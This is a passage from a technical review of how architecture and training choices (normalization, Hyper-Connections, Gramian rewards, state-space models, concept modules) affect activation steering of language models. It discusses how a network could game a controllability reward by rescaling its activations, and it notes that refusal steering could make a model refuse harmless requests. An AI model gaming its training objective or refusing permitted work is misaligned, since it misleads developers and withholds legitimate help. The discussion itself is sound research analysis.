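Arangath Joseph and colleagues found that much smaller values are enough in practice. They changed $\lambda$ in two trained models without retraining and ran 32 Wikipedia excerpts through them. In Albert, a compact transformer, token differences at the last layer collapsed when $\lambda$ was close to 0 and recovered as it moved away from 0 in either direction. In Mamba-2, a state-space model with 64 layers, the gates that multiply each layer's output prevented collapse. When the gates were removed, token differences collapsed even at $\lambda = 1$, and a larger $\lambda$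 prevented this.

These tests measured how different the tokens stayed from one another, not whether the models could still predict text. Models trained with a learnable $\lambda$ on an image task and a recall task did about as well as those with $\lambda = 1$, and sometimes better.

When $\lambda$ is very large and normalization follows each layer, the layer's own output makes up only about $1/\lambda$ of the new activation. Pushes and token differences then survive because the layers change the activation very little, but this also limits what the network can compute.

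### Normalization before or after each layer

A transformer can normalize the whole stream after each layer's addition (post-norm) or only the copy that the layer reads (pre-norm):

$$\text{post-norm: } x_{k+1} = \text{Norm}\big(x_k + f_k(x_k)\big), \qquad \text{pre-norm: } x_{k+1} = x_k + f_k\big(\text{Norm}(x_k)\big).$$

The original transformer used post-norm, and training it required a warm-up stage with a low learning rate. *On Layer Normalization in the Transformer Architecture* (2020) showed that gradients are better behaved with pre-norm, which can make the warm-up unnecessary. Pre-norm models normalize once more before predicting the next token.

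The same difference affects pushes. Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Hyper-Connections*, calculate that post-norm multiplies the old activation at each layer by

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{\sigma_i^2 + \sigma_o^2 + 2\sigma_{io}}},$$

where $\sigma_i$ and $\sigma_o$ are the standard deviations of the layer's input and output, and $\sigma_{io}$ is their covariance. If the layer's output is uncorrelated with its input and just as large, and the input has a standard deviation of 1, this factor is 0.71. After 31 more layers, the skip path has shrunk a push at the first layer to 0.00002 of its size, so shifting the final activation by 1 from there takes an energy of about 2 billion. If each layer's output is only a tenth as large as its input, the energy is 1.4. Relative units don't help here, because the stream stays the same length while the push fades.

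With pre-norm, the skip path has $a = 1$, so the push keeps its full length, but the stream grows as layers add to it. If 31 later layers each add an uncorrelated vector whose length equals the activation's at the first push, the stream becomes 5.7 times as long. The push's share of the stream falls by the same factor, compared with about 46,000 in the first post-norm example. These calculations follow only the skip path. In a real network, the layers also respond to the push, and their additions may strengthen or cancel it.

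Zhu and colleagues found that the inputs to neighbouring layers become very similar deep in a pre-norm network, so the later layers contribute less. They describe the choice of where to normalize as a seesaw between this problem and vanishing gradients. Amo Alonso and Pavone connect this problem to the finding that engineers can remove large blocks of deep layers from trained models with little loss of performance. A layer that adds little will leave a push intact, but it also does little to turn it into a change in behaviour.

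Normalizing just before the output makes the predictions depend on the direction of the last activation and not on its length. Adding a vector that only lengthens this activation therefore doesn't change the output, however large the vector is. Post-norm removes the lengthening component of an added vector at every layer.

### Phasing out normalization

As shown earlier, normalization is one reason that linear models of layers fail for large pushes. Kanavalau, Amo Alonso and Lall (2026), in *Gated Normalization Removal and Scale Anchoring in Pre-Norm Transformers*, developed a way to phase out normalization during training. Their TaperNorm replaces each normalization step with

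$$g\,\frac{h}{r(h)}\,D + (1-g)\,c\,h\,\tilde D,$$

where $h$ is the activation, $r(h)$ is its root-mean-square size, and $D$ and $\tilde D$ are learned scales for the coordinates. Training starts with $g = 1$, which is ordinary normalization. After a warm-up, the procedure sets the constant $c$ so that the second term matches the first as closely as possible, then gradually lowers $g$ to 0. Only a fixed rescaling remains, and engineers can fold it into the next weight matrix.

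Kanavalau and colleagues trained small models of 1 to 30 million parameters on simple stories. Tapering every normalization step except the final one raised the validation loss by 0.7% to 1.5%, and the largest model generated text up to 18% faster. When they fine-tuned four sizes of GPT-2 in the same way, the loss on web text was 0.1% to 1.5% higher than in versions that kept normalization. They have not tested tapering when pre-training models with billions of parameters.

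Removing the final normalization is riskier. When a model already ranks the right token first, scaling up the last activation makes the model more confident and lowers the loss, so training keeps scaling it up. Kanavalau and colleagues observed this growth and largely stopped it with a penalty that holds the activation near a fixed size. A designer comparing input energies between networks would want a similar penalty, because the scale of the activations can otherwise drift during training.

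In a tapered network, doubling a push exactly doubles what it adds to the input of the next attention part or multilayer perceptron. The linear model should therefore stay accurate for larger pushes, although attention and the multilayer perceptrons remain nonlinear. But ordinary normalization limits how much of an oversized push reaches a layer's computations, so strong steering might do more damage without it. Kanavalau and colleagues did not steer their models, so both effects are predictions.

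### Hyper-Connections

Zhu and colleagues tried to escape the seesaw by giving each token several residual streams. Their Hyper-Connections start with $n$ identical copies of the token's vector, stored as the rows of a matrix $X$. Each layer updates them with

$$X_{k+1} = H_k X_k + w_k^\top f_k(r_k X_k).$$

The weights $r_k$ combine the streams into one input for the layer, and the weights $w_k$ determine how much of the layer's output goes to each stream. The matrix $H_k$ mixes the streams as they pass to the next layer. The network learns all three and can adjust them for each token. After the last layer, the network adds the streams together. The extra computation is small because each layer still processes only one vector per token.

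In a model with 7 billion parameters, of which 1.3 billion are active for each token, Hyper-Connections with four streams reached the same loss as the ordinary design 1.8 times as fast. In a smaller model, a single stream with learned weights did slightly worse than the ordinary design, four streams did better than it, and eight streams did little better than four.

In *mHC* (2025), Xie, Wei and colleagues at DeepSeek found that this design becomes unstable in larger models. The instability arises because the mixing matrices, multiplied together across layers, replace the plain skip path and can amplify signals. In a model with 27 billion parameters, their product could amplify a signal by a factor of about 3,000 at its peak, compared with 1 for an ordinary skip connection. The training loss surged after about 12,000 steps. In a Gramian, amplification like this would make some early pushes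 appear to need extremely little energy.

Manifold-constrained Hyper-Connections address this by requiring every $H_k$ to be doubly stochastic, meaning its entries are non-negative and each row and column sums to 1. Each new stream is then a weighted average of the old ones, and no product of such matrices can lengthen a signal. The network enforces the constraint by rescaling the rows and columns in turn, 20 times. Because this is approximate, the measured amplification still reached about 1.6. The table gives scores for the 27-billion-parameter models.

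| | Ordinary residual stream | Hyper-Connections | Constrained Hyper-Connections |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBH (varied reasoning tasks) | 43.8 | 48.9 | 51.0 |
| DROP (reading comprehension) | 47.0 | 51.6 | 53.9 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 46.7 | 53.2 | 53.8 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 22.0 | 26.4 | 26.0 |
| MMLU (broad knowledge) | 59.0 | 63.0 | 63.4 |

Training with four constrained streams took 6.7% longer. DeepSeek has since used the design in its V4 models, according to the technical report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). Changing the residual stream can therefore improve a model's ordinary performance with a modest increase in training time, which supports part of the fourth premise. These results don't show whether the change makes the model easier to steer.

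### What constrained mixing does to a push

Take two streams that exchange 10% of their content at each layer, and ignore what the layers themselves add. The mixing matrix is

$$H = \begin{bmatrix} 0.9 & 0.1 \\ 0.1 & 0.9 \end{bmatrix}.$$

At each layer, the sum of the streams stays the same and their difference is multiplied by $0.9 - 0.1 = 0.8$. After 30 layers, the difference is $0.8^{30} \approx 0.001$ of its original size. If the operator can push only before the first layer, moving the final state one unit takes an energy of 1 along the sum direction and about 650,000 along the difference direction. If the operator can push before every layer and after the last, the energies are 0.032 and 0.36, respectively.

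The same pattern holds with more streams. *The Birkhoff Geometry of Manifold-Constrained Hyper-Connections* (2026) proves that every doubly stochastic mixer preserves the average of the streams exactly and keeps it separate from their differences. If mixing shrinks the differences over successive layers, they retain mainly recent layers' outputs, and early layers reach late ones only through the average. *go-mHC* (2026) reports that, in simulations, the product of many random doubly stochastic matrices approaches plain averaging.

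Differences between the streams may not matter to an operator who cares only about the final sum. In this simplified model, adding a vector to any one stream at any layer changes the sum by that vector, and spreading the push equally over four streams produces the same change with a quarter of the energy. The differences matter when the operator wants to affect what particular layers read, because layers weight the streams differently. A push that changes only the differences can also affect the output indirectly, if a layer reads it before it fades and writes a response that changes the sum.

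A designer who wants to preserve the differences between streams can either leave the streams unmixed or allow negative entries in $H_k$. *JPmHC Dynamical Isometry via Orthogonal Hyper-Connections* (2026) shows that any small doubly stochastic step away from the identity shrinks the differences. The *Birkhoff Geometry* paper shows that the only non-negative mixers that preserve the length of the differences are those that reorder the streams. With negative entries and at least three streams, $H_k$ can rotate the differences into one another while leaving the average unchanged. The mixing then has a condition number of 1 at any depth.

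### How trained models use their streams

*How Does mHC Use Its Residual Streams?* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) measures the mixing between the four residual streams of DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a model with 284 billion parameters and 43 layers. Each layer mixes the streams twice, once around its attention part and once around its feed-forward part. The paper's figures imply that a stream takes about 9% of its content from the others at each mixing step in the first half of the network, and about 2% in the second half.

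If the exchange were equally strong at every step and evenly spread among the streams, a difference present at the start would shrink to about 0.3% of its size by the middle of the network. A difference added at the middle would still have about 36% of its size at the end. These are rough estimates, because the real exchange is uneven and much of it happens at a few early steps. Like the two-stream calculation, they ignore what the layers add.

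Zhao and colleagues also tested how much the mixing matters. Replacing the mixers in the second half of the network with identity matrices raised perplexity by 1.9%, but doing the same in the first half raised it by 41%. Replacing each early mixer with its average over many tokens raised perplexity by only 0.2%. This is encouraging for linear models of the network, because a fixed mixer is exactly linear.

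A typical attention or feed-forward part used about two of the four streams, and which ones it used changed with depth. Streams 0 and 1 were the main source for 32 of the 44 reads in the first half of the network, while streams 2 and 3 were the main source for 36 of the 42 in the second half. Pushing stream 0 late in the network might have little effect, since few of the remaining layers rely on it. Activations in different streams also pointed in fairly different directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.40, so a difference-of-means vector computed from one stream may not work in another.

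Smaller models can use their streams quite differently. Alimaskina, Molodtsov and Beznosikov (2026), in *Analyzing Stream Collapse in Hyper-Connections*, found that one of four streams supplied most of the layers' input, received most of their output and held most of the interpretable features. Fixing five out of every six mixers at the identity during training barely changed perplexity on web text. Steering such a model is probably much like steering one with a single stream, provided the operator pushes the dominant stream. Giving the copies slightly different scales at the start reduced the imbalance and improved perplexity.

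Designers have not settled on how to connect the streams. Zhao and colleagues note that Tencent's Hy4-preview keeps four streams without mixing them, while Qwen3.8-Flash-Next uses data-dependent gates across four branches. If differences between streams prove useful for steering, leaving the streams unmixed should suit an operator better than constrained mixing.

No published experiments appear to add steering vectors to models with Hyper-Connections, so these consequences for steering are inferences from the architecture and from measurements of unsteered models. In the closest test, *Ablate and Rescue*, Peng, Rai and colleagues (2026) trained a constrained model with 781 million parameters and four streams. They set two streams to zero at one layer, measured how much the next-token probabilities changed, then restored one of the two and measured how much of the change this undid. After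 they removed streams 1 and 3, restoring stream 3 undid 82% of the change, and restoring stream 1 undid 67%. Streams 0 and 2 could each make up for most of the loss of the other.

In another experiment, Peng and colleagues replaced one stream's activation at one layer with its activation from a prompt that differed by a single word. Replacing stream 0 or 2 changed the output more than replacing stream 1 or 3, and stream 2 kept a strong effect well into the middle layers. The choice of stream therefore matters for interventions, but deleting a stream is a much larger change than adding a steering vector. Peng and colleagues also held the mixing matrices at their original values in the deletion tests, whereas a steering vector could change the later mixing.

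A direct test would be to train two models that differ only in their residual streams and steer both towards the same concepts. To prevent differences in scale from affecting the result, the operator would measure the size of each push relative to the model's activations and compare the models at the same loss of text quality. In the multi-stream model, the operator would also need to try adding the steering vector to each stream separately and to all of them equally.

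## Training for controllability, and models with explicit state equations

A designer can also keep the architecture and change the training, for example by adding a reward for controllability to the loss. Researchers have tried this on small models of pendulums and robots. Their results are mildly encouraging, but applying the same reward to a language model would take a lot of compute, and the reward could increase without the network becoming easier to steer.

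### Rewarding a larger Gramian

Sharma, Makarenko and colleagues (2023), in *Controllability-Constrained Deep Network Models for Enhanced Control of Dynamical Systems*, trained networks to predict the motion of a simulated pendulum with a motor at its pivot. The networks saw only images of 48 by 48 pixels. An encoder turned each image into a latent state of two numbers, a second network predicted the next latent state from the current one and the motor's torque, and a decoder turned the prediction back into an image. Ordinary training minimises the error in the predicted image. Sharma and colleagues subtracted a reward from that error:

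$$\text{loss} = \text{prediction error} - \beta \cdot \text{mean of } \ln\det W(z).$$

Here $W(z)$ is the Gramian of the model linearised around the latent state $z$, and $\beta$ is the weight of the reward. The log determinant rises with the volume of latent states reachable with one unit of energy.

They then used each model to control the pendulum. The controller tried random sequences of torques on the model, applied the first torque of the best sequence, and repeated. With $\beta = 0.5$, the control cost was about 9% lower than without the reward. Sharma and colleagues also report that the smallest eigenvalue of the Gramian rose by three orders of magnitude. However, their plot shows its natural logarithm, and a rise of three units on that scale would be only twentyfold. At larger values of $\beta$, the control cost rose again because the reward outweighed the prediction error and the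 model no longer fitted the data.

They repeated the experiment on a cart that balances a pole, with a latent state of four numbers. They report a weight of 0.005 for this system, a hundredth of the pendulum's. The cost fell, but they don't say by how much. In their examples for both systems, the models trained with the reward also predicted the images better after seven to nine steps.

The reward changed only the model of the pendulum. It probably helped because ordinary training had produced a model that responded too weakly to torque. A model that exaggerated the effect of torque would also have a large Gramian, but it would be worse for control. In a steered language model, the network is the system that the operator controls, so the reward would change that system directly. The pendulum result is therefore only weak evidence about language models.

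Sharma and colleagues believed they were the first to build a controllability constraint into a learned latent model. A few months earlier, *Data-Driven Optimal Control of Tethered Space Robot Deployment* (2023) had added a penalty for failing Kalman's rank test. But rank is a whole number that small changes to the weights almost never alter, so the penalty's gradient is almost always zero and gradient descent can't use it, whereas the log determinant changes smoothly.

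### Later objectives for robots

*Controllable Flow Matching for Online Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) uses the Gramian's smallest eigenvalue in a loss. The paper's model generates artificial experience for training simulated robots by turning random noise into a whole trajectory in a series of small steps. A second network adds control inputs to those steps. That network's loss is the squared distance from a real trajectory divided by the smallest eigenvalue, and this ratio is an upper bound on the energy needed.

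On a one-legged hopping robot, training was more stable with the control inputs than without them. The version without control inputs lacked the whole control network, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the Gramian. The pseudocode also computes the Gramian from the flow's output, but the definition uses the flow's Jacobian. If the experiments did the same as the pseudocode, the eigenvalue in the loss did not measure controllability.

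Other work has moved to simpler objectives. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity Shaping for Latent Modeling*, study robots that reject an action if the predicted outcome looks unlike the training data. A model that responds too weakly to actions predicts a familiar outcome even for a dangerous one, so the robot doesn't reject it. They add the penalty

$$\max\left(g - \|J\|_F^2,\ 0\right),$$

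where $J$ is the Jacobian of the predicted next state with respect to the action, and $\|J\|_F^2$ is the sum of its squared entries. That sum is the trace of a one-step Gramian. The penalty vanishes once the sum reaches $g$, so the model gains nothing from responding more strongly than that. They apply it only where training data is plentiful, because forcing a strong response elsewhere can magnify errors.

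With the best of three methods for detecting unfamiliar outcomes, the share of safe runs rose from 91% to 96% in a simulated driving task and from 90% to 100% in 50 runs of a real robot. With the method that had done worst on the real robot, the share rose from 15% to 75%. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that their penalty doesn't guarantee a response in every direction, the same weakness the trace has as a measure of controllability.

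A third approach trains the model so that the action can be recovered from the change in state. *Scaling Law of Neural Koopman Operators* (2026) uses it for models that represent a nonlinear system with linear equations in a larger set of coordinates. The paper warns that a model can predict well while ignoring some input directions, and that the action-recovery loss does not by itself establish controllability. *Preserving Unstable Modes Through Inverse Dynamics in JEPA World Models* (2026) uses a Gramian only in its theory. It proves that, under certain conditions, a system's unstable directions dominate the Gramian over long horizons. A reward for a large Gramian could therefore favour instability.

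### What the reward would cost in a language model

Sharma and colleagues only had to compute two-by-two and four-by-four Gramians. In a language model with 7 billion parameters, 32 layers and activations of 4,096 numbers, each layer's Jacobian has 16.8 million entries, so the 32 Jacobians have 537 million entries for one token of one prompt. Computing them takes the equivalent of about 4,096 backward passes, and combining them into a Gramian takes about as much arithmetic as another 600 forward passes. Ordinary training uses one forward and one backward pass. The developer would also have to differentiate the Gramian with respect to the weights, which takes even more computation. Applying the reward to only one token in ten thousand might make this practical, but the training signal would be noisier.

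Computing Gramians during training is slow even in much smaller systems. *The Curious Case of In-Training Compression of State Space Models* (Chahine, Rus and colleagues, 2025) tested a penalty that requires computing them at every training step, in a network whose layers had states of at most 256 numbers. With the penalty, training ran at 6% of its normal speed, and accuracy on handwritten digits was 95.9%, compared with 97.3% without it.

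A reward for a few chosen readouts takes far less compute. With ten concept scores, ten backward passes are enough to compute the ten-by-ten matrix $CWC^\top$. A developer could avoid differentiating through those passes by running the network with and without a push and rewarding the difference in the concept score. This would also capture nonlinear effects at the strength operators use. With one steering direction per layer, the full Gramian's log determinant is always minus infinity, so it can't serve as a reward.

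The concept directions also change during training. *How Does Controllability Emerge In Language Models During Pretraining?* (She, Li et al., 2025) extracted emotion vectors from a series of checkpoints of one model and found that the vectors sometimes changed direction abruptly. The developer would have to keep recomputing the vectors. Otherwise, training would reward the model for responding to directions that no longer represent the concepts.

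### The scaling loophole

Suppose a network multiplies its state by $c$ everywhere and compensates when it produces its output. If the operator's inputs are in the same units as before, each input now moves the state $c$ times as far, so

$$x' = cx, \qquad B' = cB, \qquad A' = A, \qquad W' = c^2 W.$$

The minimum energy for moving the state by one unit falls by a factor of $c^2$. But one unit is now smaller relative to the state, and the output responds to each input exactly as before.

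This could have happened in Sharma and colleagues' models. Doubling a two-number latent state raises the log determinant by 2.8, and the decoder can undo the doubling. Their loss as written has no term to prevent this, although the usual penalties in this kind of autoencoder would limit it. Stretching the latent state about 32 times would by itself raise the smallest eigenvalue a thousandfold. It would also have made their controller more forceful, because the controller minimizes squared errors in the latent state plus a small penalty on torque, and stretching enlarges those errors. Part of the 9% saving could have come from this.

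A transformer can do the same by doubling everything it writes to the residual stream. The normalization steps cancel the change, so the text stays the same, but difference-of-means vectors double too. If the operator's input is the multiplier of such a vector, the Gramian quadruples, although a multiplier of 1 has the same effect on the text as before. For a full Gramian over 4,096 dimensions, the log determinant rises by about 5,700. A language model's training loss is usually a few units per token, so the reward would far exceed it unless $\beta$ were tiny.

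Measuring the state relative to its usual variation, as suggested earlier for comparing networks, would close the loophole. Yu and colleagues' cap would only limit it, since a network could still reach the threshold by rescaling. Hankel singular values, which combine controllability with observability, would also close it. Multiplying the state by $c$ multiplies the controllability Gramian by $c^2$ and divides the observability Gramian by $c^2$, so the Hankel values don't change. None of these remedies stops a network from becoming more sensitive in every direction, so the reward would also have to count side effects on the rest of the output.

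### State equations along the text

The linear models of transformers in earlier sections are approximations. State-space language models contain linear state equations as part of their design. Each layer keeps a memory $h_t$ of fixed size, which it updates at every token:

$$h_t = A_t h_{t-1} + B_t u_t, \qquad y_t = C_t h_t.$$

The input $u_t$ is computed from the layer's activation for token $t$, and $y_t$ feeds into what the layer adds to the residual stream. In early models, $A$, $B$ and $C$ are the same for every token. In Mamba, the best-known model of this kind, they depend on the token, so the layer can keep information about some tokens in its state and let the rest decay. Processing time grows linearly with the length of the text, rather than quadratically as with full attention.

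| | Control across layers | Control across tokens |
|---|---|---|
| One step | A layer | A token |
| State | A token's activation | One layer's memory |
| Input | Steering vectors only | The text, plus any steering vectors |
| Matrices | Different at each layer | Fixed, or set by each token in Mamba |
| Horizon | Number of layers | Length of the text |

For example, let the memory be a single number with $A = 0.9$ and $B = 1$. A push of 1 at one token shrinks to 0.35 after ten more tokens and to 0.005 after fifty. But if the operator pushes by 1 at every token, the pushes add up, and their total effect on the memory approaches 10. The same steering vector can therefore have a much larger effect late in a reply than at its start.

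The Gramian across tokens also has limits. It describes only one layer's memory, but the effect on the reply also depends on the layers above, so a complete analysis would have to follow a steering vector's effect across both tokens and layers. In Mamba, a steering vector changes $A_t$, $B_t$ and $C_t$ as well as $u_t$, so the layer is linear in its memory but not in its input.

### Mamba's influence score

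Mabrok and Zafari (2025), in *Controllability Analysis of State Space-Based Language Model*, use the matrices to estimate how much each token affects a layer's later outputs. The influence score of token $k$ in a text of $T$ tokens is

$$\|C_k B_k\| + \sum_{j=k+1}^{T} \|C_j A_{j-1}\cdots A_{k+1}B_k\|.$$

The first term is the token's effect on its own output, and the sum covers its effect on later outputs through the memory. One backward sweep over the text computes every token's score. The table shows the average score in each third of the layers for three Mamba models, two of which have the same size but different training data.

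| | Mamba-130M | Mamba-2.8B | Mamba-2.8B, filtered data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early layers | 19 | 43 | 73 |
| Middle layers | 75 | 190 | 250 |
| Late layers | 217 | 283 | 457 |

Mabrok and Zafari conclude that influence grows with model size and better data, and that the middle and late layers handle most of the demanding computation. The raw scores alone can't support this, because they depend on the scale of each layer's inputs and outputs, which can differ between layers and models. The score also measures a token's effect on the output of the same layer, so changing a token at a late layer could score high and still have little effect on the text.

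Two other findings are also hard to interpret. Prompts with the key information at the end had a higher average score than prompts with it at the start (282 against 254 in the third model), but this doesn't show that the last tokens had more influence, because the averages cover all the tokens in each text and the prompts were worded differently. Mabrok and Zafari still advise putting important instructions last. Their abstract says that only the third model ranked content words above words such as "the" and "of", but the results section says all three did.

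They didn't steer any of the models, but they suggest steering generation away from sudden spikes in influence, which they think may precede bad output. For steering, it would be more useful to take the gradient of a concept score through the whole model, including how the push changes the matrices.

### Compression during training

Chahine and colleagues show that Gramians can be useful in training when the state is small and the developer computes them only occasionally. Their method, CompreSSM, starts with a large memory in each layer and shrinks it early in training by balanced truncation, a standard technique from control engineering:

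1. Compute the controllability Gramian $P$ and the observability Gramian $Q$ of the layer's state equation.
2. Take the square roots of the eigenvalues of $PQ$. These are the Hankel singular values $\sigma_i$.
3. Change coordinates so that $P$ and $Q$ become the same diagonal matrix, with the $\sigma_i$ on the diagonal.
4. Delete the coordinates with the smallest values, keep a chosen share of the total, and continue training.

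They tested this on linear recurrent units, state-space layers whose matrices don't depend on the token. In most tasks, they tried up to four reductions during the first 10% of training. The table compares accuracy for some of the smallest models.

| Task (final and original memory size) | Full size | Shrunk during training | Small from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 images (57 of 384) | 86.5% | 84.4% | 78.2% |
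| Handwritten digits (13 of 256) | 97.3% | 95.9% | 92.6% |
| Nested list operations (82 of 256) | 49.7% | 51.8% | 46.3% |
| Tracing paths in images (35 of 256) | 98.3% | 96.6% | 97.3% |

On CIFAR-10, a model that shrank to 93 dimensions reached 85.7% accuracy and trained 1.5 times as fast as the full model. The method gave no clear benefit on tasks where memory size hardly affected accuracy, such as path tracing. It relies on unimportant dimensions staying unimportant as training continues. Chahine and colleagues found that these dimensions mostly did, but can't prove this in general.

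Balanced truncation guarantees that, for any input sequence, the energy of the change in a layer's output is at most $(2\sum\sigma_i)^2$ times the energy of the input, where the sum runs over the deleted Hankel singular values. The guarantee also holds during steering, provided that the steering vector enters through the layer's normal input. Compression based on the covariance of activations has no such guarantee. The bound applies to each layer's state equation when it is truncated, and later training can change how the layer responds.

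### Training the steering instead of the network

No developer appears to have published a large language model trained with a controllability objective, but ordinary training already makes language models steerable to some extent. In one study, steering checkpoints of CrystalCoder towards anger had no notable effect until about 68% of the way through pretraining, when the effect rose sharply, although the model could already express anger on request before then. Steering towards sadness, surprise and disgust began to work later and was still unreliable at the end of pretraining. Steering may have started to work because concepts became easier to separate with a linear boundary as training went on.

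Another option is to leave the network alone and train the part that steers it. *DIAL* (2026) trains a small adapter that adjusts one layer's activations so that a language model follows a written instruction to a chosen degree $\alpha$. The training target comes from the model's own next-token probabilities with and without the instruction in the prompt:

$$p_\alpha \propto p_{\text{without}}^{\,1-\alpha}\; p_{\text{with}}^{\,\alpha}.$$

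Suppose an instruction to keep the answer short raises the probability of stopping at a given point from 0.1 to 0.4. The target probability is then 0.21 at $\alpha = 0.5$, 0.4 at $\alpha = 1$ and 0.8 at $\alpha = 2$.

The adapter works like the per-layer band rule with only a lower limit, except that it computes a new direction and threshold for every token and then partly corrects the activation's length. Training backpropagates through the later layers, so the adapter learns to account for their response without a Gramian. The target is a set of output probabilities, so the scaling loophole doesn't arise.

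The adapter for Gemma-2-9B has 20.6 million parameters and took about four GPU-hours to train. Raising $\alpha$ from 0.5 to 2 steadily raised concept expression from 0.20 to 1.42 on a scale from 0 to 2. Prompting scored 1.29. On a test that also scores relevance and fluency, the adapter scored 1.06, prompting 1.05, and the two together 1.20. Difference-of-means steering had scored 0.32. The steered model generated text at 96% to 99% of its normal speed.

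The adapter did worse on instructions that a program can check, such as using a particular format. With the adapter alone, Gemma followed every instruction in at most 54% of test prompts, compared with 73% for prompting alone and 77% for the two together. High settings can also make the text less coherent. In Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy with the prompt and the adapter together fell from 78% to 71% as $\alpha$ rose from 0.5 to 2.

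*Compositional Activation Steering Across Languages and Behaviors with Contextual Gates* (2026) trains even less. It keeps difference-of-means vectors and learns only gates that set their strength. Its loss includes a term to stop the gates from shrinking towards zero.

These methods raise the standard for networks trained for controllability. To justify the extra training, such a network would have to do more than beat an ordinary network steered with a difference-of-means vector, because an adapter trained in a few GPU-hours can already do much better than that vector.

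## Modular designs with built-in points of control

A designer can build a few points into a network where the operator's inputs are meant to work, instead of making the whole network easier to push. In control terms, the designer chooses $B$ (the directions in which the operator can push) and $C$ (the quantities the operator reads) before training, and training fits the rest of the network around them. An ordinary network's steering vectors are only estimates and may represent their concepts badly, a problem that this design could solve and better conditioning can't.

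### How Steerling-8B routes predictions through concepts

The company Guide Labs released Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters, in February 2026. It is a diffusion language model, which starts with a block of 64 masked positions and fills them in over many passes. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, describe a concept module that sits between the last transformer layer and the output step. At each position, the module does the following:

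1. It takes the final activation $h$, a vector of 4,096 numbers.
2. It computes a strength between 0 and 1 for each of 33,732 named concepts, and for each of 101,196 unnamed concepts that emerge during training.
3. It multiplies each concept's strength by that concept's learned vector. The sum over named concepts is $\hat k$, and the sum over unnamed ones is $\hat u$.
4. It computes a residual, $\varepsilon = h - \hat k - \hat u$, which holds whatever the concepts miss.
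5. It passes $\bar h = \hat k + \hat u + \varepsilon$ to the output step.

The output step is linear. The score (logit) of a possible token $y$ is the dot product of $\bar h$ with that token's output vector $W_y$, so

$$\ell_y = W_y \cdot \hat k \;+\; W_y \cdot \hat u \;+\; W_y \cdot \varepsilon.$$

If the operator raises the strength of concept $i$ by $\Delta$ and holds the other terms fixed, the logit changes by exactly $\Delta\,K_i^\top W_y$, where $K_i$ is the concept's vector. The gain $K_i^\top W_y$ is the same for every prompt, and computing it requires no Jacobian. For example, if $K_i^\top W_y = 2$ for the word "lease", raising the strength from 0 to 1 multiplies the odds of "lease" against an unaffected word by $e^2$, or about 7.4.

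The names come from an automated pipeline that labelled chunks of the training text with concepts such as gradient descent or Mediterranean cuisine. The training loss rewards the module for predicting these labels, trains the unnamed concepts to reconstruct what the named ones leave out, and penalises overlap between the two groups.

### Adding, removing and combining concepts

The concept module comes after the last layer, so no later layer can turn an edit there into a change of content. Madsen and colleagues therefore add concepts earlier. They scale the concept's vector to a unit vector $e_c$ and add $\gamma e_c$ at every masked position, in a chosen layer and every layer after it. Because they add it only at masked positions, the steering fades as the model fills in the text.

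Concepts are combined by adding their vectors and rescaling the sum to length 1. If the vectors are at right angles to each other, each of two concepts gets 71% of the push it would get alone, and each of four gets 50%.

The strength is

$$\gamma = \frac{\tau}{\max_y\, e_c^\top W_y},$$

where $\tau$ is the largest logit change the operator wants. With $\tau = 4$, a concept whose vector can raise some token's logit by 2 gets a push of 2, and one whose vector can raise a logit by only 0.5 gets a push of 8. This calibration measures the gain at the output step and ignores the layers in between. Once the operator pushes at earlier layers, the exact gain no longer applies, and the problems of steering an ordinary transformer return. A push of 8 could also do more damage on the way than a push of 2.

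Removing a concept takes more than subtracting its vector, which lowers the logits of tokens that match the concept but also raises those of tokens that point the opposite way. For a concept about academic publishing, subtraction promoted unrelated words such as "breakpoints". Madsen and colleagues combine subtraction with a correction that lowers only the logits of matching tokens. *Steering Interpretable Language Models* (Nguyen, 2026) describes a simpler method that removes the concept's contribution inside the module.

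### What the steering tests found

In Guide Labs' tests, a language model gave each text two scores from 0 to 2, one for how strongly it expressed the concept and one for quality. The harmonic mean of the two averages is low if either is low.

| | Concept | Quality | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 test (100 concepts), unsteered | 0.015 | 1.633 | 0.029 |
| February 2026 test, steered | 0.783 | 1.371 | 0.997 |
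| End of pretraining (72 concepts), unsteered | 0.033 | 1.108 | 0.065 |
| End of pretraining, prompted | 0.908 | 1.588 | 1.156 |
| End of pretraining, steered | 1.072 | 0.972 | 1.020 |
| After further training, steered | 1.247 | 1.064 | 1.148 |

At the end of pretraining, steering expressed the concept more strongly than prompting did, but prompting had the better overall score. About a third of the concepts never became active in the module at any steering strength, so a built-in input doesn't guarantee a response. Madsen and colleagues attribute these failures to training, during which the model never received an added concept vector and so didn't learn to respond to one.

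They addressed this with four short phases of steering training, which made up about 1% of a further 150 billion training tokens. During these phases, they added a concept's vector at positions where the text expressed that concept. One loss rewarded the module for activating the concept, and another rewarded the output for containing words typical of it. This resembles the earlier suggestion to reward a network's measured response to a push instead of its Gramian.

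A smaller experiment isolated the effect of these phases. They raised the concept score only from 1.208 to 1.244, but they raised quality from 0.989 to 1.139 and hardly changed benchmark scores. Most of the improvement in concept expression since pretraining therefore came from the other parts of the further training. The final model's overall score of 1.148 is no better than the score prompting achieved before the further training.

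Guide Labs' *Alignment Without Retraining* (2026) reports that, in the company's own test, steering also reduced the share of harmful prompts that succeeded from 80% to 29%. The operator either suppressed the concepts behind a harmful reply or copied in the pattern of concepts from the sentence "I cannot help with that". The second method could easily make the model refuse harmless requests too, which the test could not detect because it used only harmful ones. Guide Labs says that steering beat fine-tuning on 10,000 examples, but the fine-tuned model was a version of Llama, so the result could reflect differences between the models as well as between the methods.

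An independent test was much less favourable. Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability without actionability*, asked Steerling-8B to judge whether patients' messages described a hazard that needed urgent action. In cases written by physicians, it missed 85 hazards and caught 47. For each case, the researchers edited the 20 concepts most associated with its type of hazard. At the best setting they tried, these edits corrected 17 of the misses but turned 25 correct detections into misses. Editing random concepts corrected 26 misses and lost 29 correct detections.

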